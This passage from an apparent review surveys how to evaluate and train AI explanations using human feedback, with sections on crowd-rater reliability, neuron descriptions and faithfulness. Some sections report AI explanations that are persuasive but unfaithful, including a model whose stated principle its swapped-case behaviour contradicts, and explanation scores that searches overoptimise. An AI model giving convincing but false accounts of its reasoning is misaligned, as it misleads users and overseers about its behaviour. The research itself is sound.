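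| An ideal reader of the scans | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Guo and colleagues distinguish three quantities:

- The theoretic value is how much the ideal reader gains from the scans over the best decision without them. Here it is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, because never doing a biopsy is better than always doing one (0.40).
- The human-complementary value is how much better the ideal reader does with the scans than with only the doctors' unaided decisions to go on, which is 0.60 − 0.52 = 0.08.
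- The behavioural value is what the explanation actually adds for the doctors, which is 0.56 − 0.52 = 0.04, or half of what remained to be gained.

The theoretic value doesn't depend on the explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the model's input and output is no use to an ideal reader who already has both, because it contains no new information. It can only help people use information they would otherwise miss. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend testing people without explanations first, to see whether an explanation could add anything.

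Which explanation is best can also depend on how often the model is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the decision experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people did 15 points better with similar meals than with ingredient lists when the AI was wrong, and 3 points worse when it was right. If these averages are accurate, similar meals give higher overall accuracy whenever the AI is wrong in more than one case in six. They would be better at even lower error rates if following a wrong recommendation did more harm than rejecting a right one.

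Guo and colleagues applied their method to two earlier studies, scoring decisions by accuracy. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Without help, they used only about a fifth of the available information, which left much room for improvement. Showing them heatmaps over the words raised accuracy by 10 points, and showing them similar reviews raised it by 8. But heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7, which suggests that much of the gain didn't depend on which words were highlighted.

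In the other study, by Bansal and others, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. Explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 points and +1 point. Most explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, and Guo and colleagues argue that their framework would have predicted the poor results. They argued this after the results were known, so a prediction made before a new study would be a stronger test. They also cite a meta-analysis of many studies of people making decisions with AI, which found that explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

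### Explanations trained on people's decisions

Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to write explanations that improve people's decisions, and compared it with one trained on people's preferences. Participants judged whether a person or an AI had written a short post. Half of the posts came from Reddit before the release of ChatGPT, and a language model wrote the other half from summaries of those posts. Each explanation was a short list of hints, such as to look for informal, emotional language, without a verdict on who wrote the post.

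The researchers first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, using explanations from existing language models. The volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing.

Next, the researchers fitted a learned score, which they call a simulator, to these decisions. The open-weight language model Qwen 3.6 turned each post and its explanation into a list of 5,120 numbers. Five small neural networks used the list to predict the probability that a person would answer "AI", and the simulator averaged their predictions. Its average loss (−ln *p*, as in the Bradley-Terry model) was 0.57 on new posts. A version given only the post had a loss of 0.67, and always predicting 50% would give 0.69. Adding the explanation therefore improved the predictions much more than the post alone did.

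When two explanations of the same post led to different accuracy, the simulator ranked them correctly 64% of the time, counting ties as half right. Accuracy for each explanation was based on only about four decisions, so some of the differences were probably due to chance.

The last step was reinforcement learning. Qwen wrote eight explanations for each post, and each one earned

reward = ln *q*,

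where *q* is the simulator's probability that a reader would give the right answer. Raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.18 to the reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.12, so the model gains most from fixing explanations that mislead people. Training made the explanations with above-average rewards more likely, with small penalties for length and for moving too far from the original model. Only the reward used the right answer. Qwen had to write its hints without being told who wrote the post.

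For the rival model, 1,819 people made 18,891 choices between pairs of explanations. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to these choices, using nearly the same networks, and trained Qwen on it in the same way.

They then tested seven conditions on 1,277 new participants, who made 14,789 decisions about 678 new posts. The table shows the estimated accuracy after adjusting for differences between people and between posts.

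| What people saw with the post | All posts | Written by people | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations trained on human decisions | 63.8% | 66.7% | 60.8% |
| Explanations trained on simulated decisions | 55.2% | 61.9% | 48.3% |
| Explanations from a model trained to detect AI text itself | 54.7% | 61.1% | 48.2% |
| Explanations trained on human preferences | 54.0% | 62.9% | 44.9% |
| Untrained model, given examples of helpful and misleading explanations | 53.1% | 63.3% | 42.6% |
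| Untrained model | 51.2% | 59.9% | 42.4% |
| No explanation | 50.2% | 55.0% | 45.4% |

In a separate check, 85 people preferred the explanations produced by preference training to those from existing models in 62.2% of 550 choices. But people who can't tell who wrote a post also can't tell which explanation points to the right author. For some AI-written posts, one explanation in the pair pointed towards an AI author and the other towards a human one, and people chose the one pointing towards AI only 50.8% of the time. The direction still had a large effect when they had to decide who wrote a post. Their accuracy on AI-written posts was 65.3% with explanations that pointed towards AI and 37.3% with explanations that pointed towards a human.

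When one explanation was more than 50 words longer than the other, people picked the longer one 58.7% of the time, but smaller differences hardly affected their choices. People in Balepur and colleagues' study were biased towards short plans instead, so a developer can't apply the same length correction everywhere.

In the condition with simulated decisions, Qwen made the decisions in place of the participants. It was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% for people given the same explanations. Shu and colleagues suggest that Qwen could already recognise AI writing. If so, its decisions would contain little information about which hints help people who can't.

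The comparison has some weaknesses. The conditions did not all run at the same time, and only 97 people saw the preference-trained explanations, compared with 325 for the decision-trained ones. Visitors to the website may have differed between periods, although the effect would have to be large to explain a gap of almost ten points. Of the four trained models, the simulator overestimated accuracy only for the decision-trained one, predicting 71.2% when people's unadjusted accuracy was 63.7%. This suggests some overoptimisation.

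The hints may also be an indirect way of telling people the model's verdict. For AI-written posts, 81.4% of the decision-trained explanations pointed towards an AI author, compared with less than 40% for every other method. No condition gave people only the model's verdict, so we can't tell whether the hints helped more than the verdict alone would have. They may well have helped less, since the model trained to detect AI text classified 85.6% of posts correctly by itself.

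The method also worked on a second task, in which people read a short speech from the US Congress and judged whether the speaker was a Democrat or a Republican. People were right 61.7% of the time with decision-trained explanations, 51.2% with explanations from an untrained model that had been shown examples, and 50.7% with no explanation. This test didn't include preference-trained explanations.

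In both tasks, the explanations helped people judge a text, which is different from helping them understand the model that wrote the explanations. Participants did not have to predict Qwen's verdict on a post, and the reward did not depend on whether the hints reflected Qwen's reasons. A hint could improve people's decisions even if Qwen had not used it to reach its own verdict. To train for understanding, a developer could reward explanations that help readers predict the model's verdicts on posts other than the ones explained, as in Hase and Bansal's forward test. If readers made predictions about the same posts, the model could earn the reward by revealing its verdict in the explanation.

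## Whose answers count, and how many are needed?

Suppose 100 people say which of the two income trees is easier to use, and 60 choose the small one. It could be that 60 people would always choose the small tree and 40 the other, or that everyone finds the trees about equally easy and picks the small one six times out of ten. The developer can find out by asking the same people again a week later. Everyone will repeat their answer if their preferences are settled, but only about 52% will (0.6² + 0.4²) if their answers are mostly chance.

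Collecting more answers averages out chance variation, but not settled differences in preference. If people split 60–40, asking more of them measures the split more precisely, but the developer still has to decide whether the score should predict the majority's answer, the average, or the answer of the person who will use the tree.

There is some evidence that lasting differences between people matter. In a study by Pegler and colleagues that used packing puzzles, accounting for individual differences more than doubled the explained variance in people's choices. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) reports that people favoured explanations they could readily accept given their existing knowledge or beliefs, which vary from person to person.

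### The noise ceiling

The reliability of a rating is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between explanations. If one person's ratings have a reliability of 0.3, the other 70% of the variance comes from the rater and the moment. The mean of *k* people's ratings has a reliability of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the reliability of one person's ratings. For five people, this is 1.5 / 2.2 ≈ 0.68. The highest correlation that any score can have with the mean rating is the square root of its reliability, because no score can predict the random part. This is the noise ceiling.

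| People per explanation | Reliability of their mean | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

A score that correlates at 0.5 with the mean of five people's answers would therefore correlate at about 0.5 / 0.83 ≈ 0.6 with the mean for an unlimited number of such people.

The human benchmark for PASTA, the score for image explanations, is how well a single annotator matches the most common of five ratings. Kazmierczak and colleagues' description suggests the annotator is one of the five, which would inflate the agreement. If five people picked ratings at random on a five-point scale, each would match the group's most common answer about 46% of the time, compared with 20% for a sixth person outside the group.

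A fairer test would compare each annotator with the other four. This still wouldn't give a noise ceiling, because a good scorer can predict a group's answer better than one inconsistent person can. With a reliability of 0.3, one person's ratings correlate at only 0.45 with the mean ratings of five other people, while a perfect scorer's would correlate at 0.83. So we don't know how much PASTA's scorer could improve.

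The ceiling also depends on who the raters are. PASTA's ratings come from only 24 people, and more ratings from the same people would be weak evidence about anyone else. The eight other datasets that Kazmierczak and colleagues list had between 46 and 241 participants. They note that a small group is easier to train and supervise, but may bring its own biases.

### Crowd workers, researchers and specialists

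Suh and colleagues found that many papers tested explanations on college students and that some had only two or three domain experts. In other papers, they could not tell who the participants were.

Students or crowd workers may be good enough if the task needs no special knowledge. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people images that strongly activate one part of a neural network and asked which of two new images would also activate it. People who knew this type of network did not do significantly better than people who didn't. Both groups did better with photographs than with synthetic images made to activate that part of the network. With only 23 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for experts, but the task mainly requires matching pictures.

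Knowledge matters more when the explanation concerns a decision that experts could make themselves. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, conclude that such experts rely less on explanations of single recommendations, because they can judge the raw data, and more on explanations of how the model works overall. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes research in which only machine learning experts gained a better understanding of the learning process. A score fitted to crowd workers' answers would therefore probably be too low for some explanations that suit doctors or engineers.

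Specialists don't always agree with one another. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (2026) cites a 2021 study of medical AI explanations in which agreement within groups of experts ranged from −0.08 to 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If we treat 0.31 as the reliability of one expert, the mean of three experts has a reliability of 0.57 and a noise ceiling of 0.76. Some disagreement may be lasting. According to the same paper, control theorists value mathematical rigour, while practitioners value simple advice they can act on.

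Participants' familiarity with AI can also change the result. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations raised trust more among people who often used AI than among people who rarely did. So a developer who recruits from a different website could get a different estimate of the same explanation's benefit.

Even if two groups agree, both may be wrong. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) describes a robot that explained its actions only with numbers. People with and without a background in AI both trusted the numbers more than was warranted. Those with the background associated numbers with logical reasoning, while the others assumed that anything they couldn't understand must be intelligent.

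### Attention and practice

Researchers often use practice questions or attention checks to exclude careless participants. In the larger experiment with alien meals and medicines, practice questions excluded more than half of the participants. Such checks remove people who click at random, but also people who make an effort and still find the rules too hard. The remaining response times come from relatively able readers, so a score fitted to them may underestimate how much trouble other people would have.

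Researchers also choose whether each person sees every explanation or only one. Suppose people's general speed varies with a standard deviation of 12 seconds, and each person's time on a given tree varies by another 5 seconds. If 30 people use both income trees, differences in general speed cancel out, and the difference between the trees has a standard error of about 1.3 seconds. If each tree is used by a separate group of 30 people, the standard error is about 3.4 seconds. The second design would need about 400 people in total to match the precision of the first.

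People who see all the explanations learn as they go. Practice makes them faster, so researchers should vary the order. Varying the order doesn't help if the first explanation gives away the answer to a later question. For example, someone who has read an explanation of a statement can't go back to judging it without one. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) tested whether explanations help people judge if a statement is true, and allowed each crowd worker to do only one version of the task.

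Borowski and colleagues deliberately gave participants practice by telling them the right answer after every trial, because they wanted to measure the best performance people could reach with the images. Newcomers without this feedback might do worse.

### Rating descriptions of neurons

Researchers usually check a description of a neuron, such as "dog", by showing crowd workers the images that activate the neuron most and asking whether the description fits. But a description can fit these images and still be poor. Suppose a neuron responds only to ten pictures of dachshunds in a set of 1,000 pictures, 200 of which show animals. "Animal" fits all ten, but it would wrongly lead a reader to expect the neuron to respond to the other 190 animal pictures.

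*Beyond Top Activations* (2026), by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, instead scores a description by the correlation, across all images, between the neuron's activation and the presence of the described concept. For the dachshund neuron, "dachshund" would score 1 and "animal" about 0.2. A description also scores lower if it leaves out part of what the neuron responds to. One real neuron in the study responded to both trains and invertebrates, so neither word alone describes it well.

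To compute the correlation exactly, people would have to label all 50,000 images in the test set. With three workers per image, this would cost about $600 for one description of one neuron. A small random sample is cheaper but often useless. If 50 of the 50,000 images show the concept, a random sample of 180 has an 84% chance of containing none of them.

Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, which picks informative images more often and corrects for it afterwards. The correlation is an average, over all images, of

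(standardised activation) × (standardised presence of the concept).

Images for which this product is far from zero contribute most, so the method picks images roughly in proportion to the product's size. Nobody knows yet which images contain the concept, so the method uses a guess from SigLIP, a vision-language model. One pick in five is completely random. If the method was 50 times more likely than random sampling to pick an image, the worker's answer about that image gets 1/50 of the weight.

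This reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13. Oikarinen and colleagues compared the methods on samples of 180 images and found that the gain depends on how well SigLIP recognises a neuron's concept. For the roughly half of neurons whose concepts SigLIP recognised almost perfectly, importance sampling reduced the average error in the correlation from 68% to 9%. For concepts that SigLIP could barely recognise, the error stayed at 27%.

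Oikarinen and colleagues accepted only workers in the United States with more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%, but still estimated that these workers answered wrongly 23% of the time. If one image in 1,000 shows a concept, a worker with this error rate would wrongly mark about 230 of the others as showing it.

Majority voting treats two "yes" answers out of three as a yes. Bayesian aggregation also takes into account how rare the concept is. Suppose 5% of images contain it. Two workers out of three would say yes with probability proportional to 0.77² × 0.23 ≈ 0.136 if the concept is there, and 0.23² × 0.77 ≈ 0.041 if it isn't. The probability that it is there is then

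0.05 × 0.136 / (0.05 × 0.136 + 0.95 × 0.041) ≈ 0.15.

Three yes answers would raise the probability to 66%. The starting probability of 5% can also be replaced with SigLIP's estimate for the particular image. If that estimate is 50%, two yes answers out of three give 77%.

Bayesian aggregation cut the ratings needed per image by a factor of about three. Together, the two techniques made the evaluation about 40 times cheaper, and the final study covered 1,000 pairs of neurons and descriptions for $2,160 instead of an estimated $90,000. The first version of the paper, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), had covered 1,000 pairs for $720, with two workers per image and 90 images per pair. It assumed an error rate of 13%, based on five neurons with unambiguous concepts. The later version estimated the rate from ten neurons and used three workers per image and 180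 images per pair.

The study compared five ways of writing descriptions, using 100 neurons from each of two image networks. The table gives the average correlations, with and without SigLIP's guesses in the aggregation.

| Method | How it finds a description | With SigLIP's guesses | Workers' answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Fits concepts to the whole range of activations | 0.213 | 0.114 |
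| CLIP-Dissect | Matches activations to concepts with a vision-language model | 0.146 | 0.098 |
| INVERT | Searches for the image label that best separates high from low activations | 0.132 | 0.081 |
| MAIA | Lets a language model run experiments on the neuron | 0.113 | 0.072 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Has a language model describe the strongest activations | 0.104 | 0.085 |

Linear Explanations came first both ways, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant with the workers' answers alone. Its larger lead in the other column may be partly circular, because the version in the study learned its descriptions from SigLIP's labels, so SigLIP's guesses are likely to agree with them. A test without raters gives some independent support. Researchers used the descriptions to find neurons that could recognise new kinds of images, and Linear Explanations also did best on this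 test, though it practically tied with CLIP-Dissect on one of the three datasets.

The two methods based on language models did worse than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that the language-model methods focus on the strongest activations, which makes their descriptions too specific, and that their quality varies more from neuron to neuron. Evaluations that show only the strongest activations would hide the excess specificity. But no method did well, and the best average correlation was about 0.2.

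Better raters would also help. On the ten validation neurons, agreement beyond chance was 0.77 among three of the researchers and 0.40 among the crowd workers. In the main study, agreement was only 0.19 for one network and 0.27 for the other, partly because some descriptions were vague. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that crowd workers may favour simple descriptions over ones that require specialist knowledge. Bayesian aggregation can't correct for this, because it assumes that workers make mistakes independently. If most of them can't tell an ibex from other goats, adding workers makes the method assign a higher probability to the wrong answer.

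### A separate score for each person

If readers have lasting differences in what they find interpretable, a developer can fit a separate score for each of them. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021), in *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation*, do this for mathematical formulas with a system called ML-PIE. As in the earlier work on formulas, genetic programming searches for formulas that are accurate and score well on interpretability, but here the score changes during the search. For about ten minutes, the user sees pairs of formulas and clicks on the more interpretable one in each pair.

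A small neural network predicts the user's taste from six counts, including a formula's size and its number of different variables. To measure the network's uncertainty, the system scores each formula ten times, randomly switching off a quarter of the network's units each time. It then chooses questions about formulas whose scores are far apart, because the user's answer would probably add little where the scores are close together. In a simulation, the network learned faster this way than with randomly chosen questions.

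The network first learns to imitate the shared score from the earlier survey on 100 random formulas, so the search has a reasonable target before the user has clicked on anything.

Sixty-one engineering students used the system on data about house prices, credit approval or both. Virgolin and colleagues used each student's score to rank about 9,000 formulas, and measured the differences between rankings on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 is the difference expected between random rankings. Two students' rankings differed by 0.13 on average, though some pairs differed much more. A student's ranking differed from the shared score's ranking by about 0.20 and from a ranking by size by about 0.25.

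Virgolin and colleagues take the large differences as a sign that some users need personal scores. But nobody used the system twice on the same data to see how much one person's score would change. Some of the disagreement could be due to chance, since the networks learned from limited feedback. The shared starting point could also have made the students' rankings look more alike than their tastes were.

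At the end, students compared formulas from their own search with equally accurate ones from searches that used the shared score or size, without knowing which search each came from. Among the simpler formulas, students showed little preference for any search. Among the more complex ones, they preferred their own to those from the shared score by a margin of almost 15% for house prices and 10% for credit. They also preferred their own to those from the size-based search by 20% for house prices, but preferred the size-based ones by about 7% for credit, where even the accurate formulas were fairly simple.

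These gains are modest, and personalisation may not explain all of them. The shared score came from a different survey, used only four counts and combined them only by addition. A fairer comparison would be with the same neural network fitted to all the students' answers together, which might have done nearly as well because the students mostly agreed. But personal scores could matter more outside this experiment, because the students did not know what the variables meant and could only judge the form of a formula. Bankers, for example, might disagree about which variables belong in a credit formula.

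### Personal or shared?

A personal score can improve more on a shared score when more of the disagreement between people is lasting. Suppose 30% of the variance in a single answer is shared between people, 30% comes from lasting differences and 40% is chance. The best shared score would have a correlation of √0.3 ≈ 0.55 with one person's answers, and the best personal score would have a correlation of √0.6 ≈ 0.77. If lasting differences made up only 5%, the personal score would reach only 0.59, which may not justify the extra questions. A developer can estimate these shares by asking some people the same questions twice.

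A shared score makes sense when one explanation, such as a bank's standard refusal letter, has to serve many readers, or when researchers want to compare methods. A personal score makes more sense for an analyst who uses the same system every day and can spend ten minutes answering questions. As a compromise, a hospital could fit one score for doctors and another for patients, which needs fewer answers per person than personal scores and still accounts for the largest differences.

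Personal scores also reflect a reader's mistaken assumptions about the model. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, some participants dismissed features such as gender, marital status and age as irrelevant to the AI's decision. If a loan model does use these features, a score fitted to one of these participants would be higher for explanations that omit them.

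## Can a learned score tell a true explanation from a convincing one?

Suppose a rater sees a photograph of a husky, the predicted label "husky", and a heatmap over the muzzle and ears. The label could come from a classifier that relies on the animal's face, or from one that predicts "husky" whenever the image contains no snow. The heatmap is accurate only for the first classifier, but the rater sees the same heatmap in both cases and has no reason to rate it differently.

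A score fitted to these ratings has the same limitation. PASTA's scorer receives the image, the heatmap and the predicted class, but no information about how the classifier would respond to other images, so it gives the heatmap the same score for both classifiers, however many ratings the developer collects.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need an explanation. For the same reason, nobody can provide correct labels for training a score to measure faithfulness. They want researchers to keep people's opinions of explanations out of faithfulness tests. They also reject tests that compare an explanation with the reasons a person would give, since a model may have reached its output for reasons no person would think of.

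Ratings can still correlate with faithfulness if a model usually relies on sensible features. Suppose a classifier relies on the animal in 90 of 100 photographs and on the background in the other ten. One explanation method always highlights the animal, and another always highlights whatever the classifier used. If raters approve exactly those heatmaps that highlight the animal, they will approve the first method's heatmaps 100 times and the second's 90 times. A score fitted to their ratings would favour the first method, even though it is wrong in the ten cases where someone needs to discover a fault.

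Measuring how well people perform a task with an explanation doesn't necessarily show whether the explanation is true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heatmaps highlight random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions because they would learn to distrust the output when punctuation was highlighted. But the highlighted words and marks would have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its output.

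### Steering heatmaps with a learned score

The gap between convincing and faithful matters more when a developer uses the score to produce explanations. Kazmierczak and colleagues did this with RISE, a method that covers an image with many random masks and records how the classifier responds to what is left. RISE normally rates each mask by the probability that the classifier still gives to the predicted class. They changed the rating to

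λ × PASTA score + (1 − λ) × class probability,

where λ runs from 0 to 1. The PASTA score here predicts how closely an explanation matches the one a rater would give.

Suppose PASTA scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. One mask leaves the class probability at 0.9 and has a PASTA score of 0.4, while another leaves the probability at 0.3 and has a PASTA score of 0.8. The first mask gets the higher rating if λ is below 0.6, and the second if λ is above 0.6.

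Adding the PASTA score made the heatmaps slightly better at locating objects and left fewer vague patches. At λ = 1, however, the heatmaps began to "hallucinate zones of interest" and leave out others. The formula no longer includes the class probability at this setting, so the classifier influences the heatmap only through the class it predicted. Kazmierczak and colleagues warn that this setting may not give useful explanations.

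There are two possible reasons for the invented regions. People might like these heatmaps, in which case the score predicts their ratings correctly but the ratings ignore faithfulness. Or people might dislike them, in which case the search has found heatmaps that the score overrates. Only the second case is overoptimisation. The researchers describe sample images, but we can't tell from these which reason applies.

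Overoptimisation is likely in a case like this. PASTA's rank correlation with people's answers was only 0.50 on its best question, so its scores contain many errors that a search could find. Its raters had also seen only heatmaps from ordinary explanation methods, which all depend on the classifier in some way. A search that ignores the classifier can produce heatmaps unlike any of these, and there are no ratings of such heatmaps to correct the score's mistakes. The higher scores for large heatmaps may be one such mistake. Raters slightly preferred maps that spread over more of the image, but the score may also be high for maps larger than they would have liked.

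Using the score only to choose among heatmaps from existing methods did not measurably reduce faithfulness. For each image, the researchers picked the heatmap with the highest PASTA score. The chosen heatmaps had an average faithfulness of 0.063, compared with 0.058 for all the methods together. Every candidate came from a method designed to explain the classifier, so choosing by score could not introduce new regions. Both averages are close to zero on a scale where 1 is perfect, though, so there was little faithfulness to lose.

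### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Language models write fluent explanations for both right and wrong answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether these explanations help people spot wrong answers. They recruited 125 high-school graduates and gave each eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but most could not solve the problems. For each problem, they judged whether an answer from the language model DeepSeek R1 was correct, and they earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

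One group saw only the answers. Another also saw R1's reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering, and a third saw a summary of the trace. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the explanations for the other two groups. One of these groups saw an argument for the answer, and the other saw arguments for and against it. Participants who saw an explanation also said whether it helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer.

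| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Overall accuracy | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

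People rated the one-sided arguments best for showing how the AI reached its answer, although V3 wrote them afterwards and had played no part in producing the answers. They rated traces worst. Traces are harder to read and may not be faithful either, but R1 did generate them while producing its answer. A score fitted to these ratings would favour one-sided arguments, the format with which people accepted the most wrong answers.

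In some groups, people missed more errors when they found the explanation helpful. The published percentages imply that people accepted 84% of the wrong answers when they rated the trace helpful, and 22% when they didn't. The figures are 71% and 18% for summaries, and 60% and 50% for one-sided arguments. The pattern reversed for arguments on both sides, with 45% and 50%. These figures don't prove that convincing traces caused the mistakes, because people gave the ratings after judging the answer, and accepting an answer may make someone more inclined to call its explanation helpful.

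The differences between the groups are less certain. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the gap between 54.2% and 58.0% could easily be chance, as could the apparent benefit of hearing both sides. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so Palod and colleagues go too far in concluding that traces, like one-sided arguments, persuade people regardless of whether the answer is right. Among the answers each group accepted, the share that were wrong was highest in the group that saw no explanation (47.3%).

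Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied how persuasive the explanations were. Their 320 participants judged either whether a person in census records earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 67 to 76% of cases. Three of the four groups also saw GPT-4o's explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

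The researchers predicted before collecting the data that more persuasive explanations would make decisions less accurate, but accuracy did not change detectably. People did follow the AI significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone, and extreme persuasion had no additional effect. An exploratory analysis suggests that the extra reliance didn't help because it rose at least as much for wrong predictions as for right ones. A developer who used reliance as human feedback would therefore favour explanations that did not detectably improve decisions. Persuasion might do more harm in practice, because participants learned the right answer after every case and real users rarely do.

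### A minimum level of faithfulness

One remedy is to score every candidate explanation for faithfulness, discard those below a fixed threshold, and use human feedback to rank the rest. With the weighted sum in the RISE experiment, by contrast, a high human score can compensate for low faithfulness. Suppose one heatmap has a faithfulness of 0.6 and a human score of 0.5, and another has 0.2 and 1.0. The second has the higher equally weighted average (0.60 against 0.55), but a minimum faithfulness of 0.4 excludes it.

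Such a minimum requires a graded measure of faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg call for. They consider perfect faithfulness practically unattainable because explanations simplify the model and so lose information. They want researchers to establish when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful, perhaps only for particular tasks or kinds of input.

The available measures can be wrong. A common test removes the words that an explanation marks as important and checks whether the output changes. The test assumes that each word contributes independently. If a film review contains both "superb" and "excellent", removing either one may leave the output positive, and the test would wrongly count that word as unimportant.

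Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that tests of this kind are unreliable for language models. A model may predict the same sentiment after researchers remove every word that expresses it. It may also change its output because of a missing comma, or give different outputs for the same input. An explanation may therefore fail the test for reasons that have little to do with the explanation itself. A search can also exploit errors in the test, just as it can exploit errors in a learned score.

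Choosing the minimum faithfulness score is also difficult. The existing image methods average 0.058, so a strict minimum could leave hardly any to rank, while a low one would exclude very few. Models that people can read, such as the two income trees, don't need a minimum, so the developer can rely on human feedback to choose between them.

### Predicting the model on altered inputs

Another remedy keeps the human answers but checks them against the model's behaviour. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) measures counterfactual simulatability, which is whether an explanation of one input allows people to infer the model's outputs on related inputs.

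In one of their examples, someone asks GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. GPT-4 answers yes and explains that a BLT contains bacon and that, for religious reasons, people in Morocco seldom eat pork. The explanation is logical and its facts are right, so a rater would probably approve of it. It also implies that GPT-4 would say pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca, but GPT-4 says it isn't.

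The researchers measure this by having a language model write up to ten follow-up questions for each explanation. People say what the explanation implies about how the model being explained would answer each question, or that it implies nothing. Precision is the share of their inferences that match that model's real answers. If people infer six answers and five match, the precision is 5/6, or 83%. An explanation could get high precision by applying to hardly anything else, so the researchers also measure generality, which is one minus the average similarity between the questions whose answers people could infer.

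On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of 77% to 84%. As a check, the researchers made a model justify an answer it had rejected. These forced explanations had a precision of 38%, compared with 83% for normal ones, so the measure can detect explanations that misrepresent the model.

Plausibility ratings could not have replaced the precision measurement. Other people rated how plausible each explanation was, and among four explanations of the same question, plausibility and precision correlated at only about 0.01. Disagreement among raters doesn't account for this result, since two people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.39. However, each precision figure rests on only about six usable questions, so noise could hide a modest relationship. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models for human approval may not make their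 explanations more precise.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) added a comparison without explanations. Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first after seeing only its answer to the original question, then after also seeing its explanation. The explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

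With 700 predictions in each condition, a gain of two points may well be chance. If separate groups had made the predictions, an 80% chance of detecting such a gain would require roughly 9,000 predictions per group. The result also depended on how the researchers altered the questions, from a gain of six points when they added background facts to a loss of two points when GPT-3.5 wrote the questions. Some volunteers abandoned a correct prediction because of a convincing but irrelevant detail. One read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

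### More encouraging results, and a warning about training

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found larger benefits, though AI models made the predictions. They asked 18 language models to classify cases such as patients, employees and people in census records, and to explain each answer. Five other models then predicted the answers to similar cases, with and without the explanations. The measure of success is

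(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the explanations provide 30% of the possible improvement. The actual figure ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on which model wrote the explanations.

An altered case that is too close to the original is easy to predict without the explanation, and one that is too different tests the model's general knowledge instead of its explanation. Mayne and colleagues therefore used real records that differed from the original in at most two features, such as a person's education and working hours. Using real records also avoids impossible combinations of features.

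In 5 to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle continue into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to continue, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A rater could not have known from the original answer that the stated principle was false.

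Training a model to explain itself doesn't guarantee better explanations. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that finds odd behaviour in language models and investigates it by altering the prompt. In one case, Google's model Gemma misread what the function randomNum(max, min) does in 26 of 30 attempts. After the system renamed the inputs a and b, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30. The explanation that the input names misled Gemma therefore passes a test that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

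Karvonen and colleagues then trained models to produce explanations like those from the investigations. The new explanations helped weak AI predictors but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims about altered prompts were often wrong. The investigations' explanations were often compelling, but the researchers expected many to be partly wrong too, so they used only the measured effects of altered prompts as ground truth.

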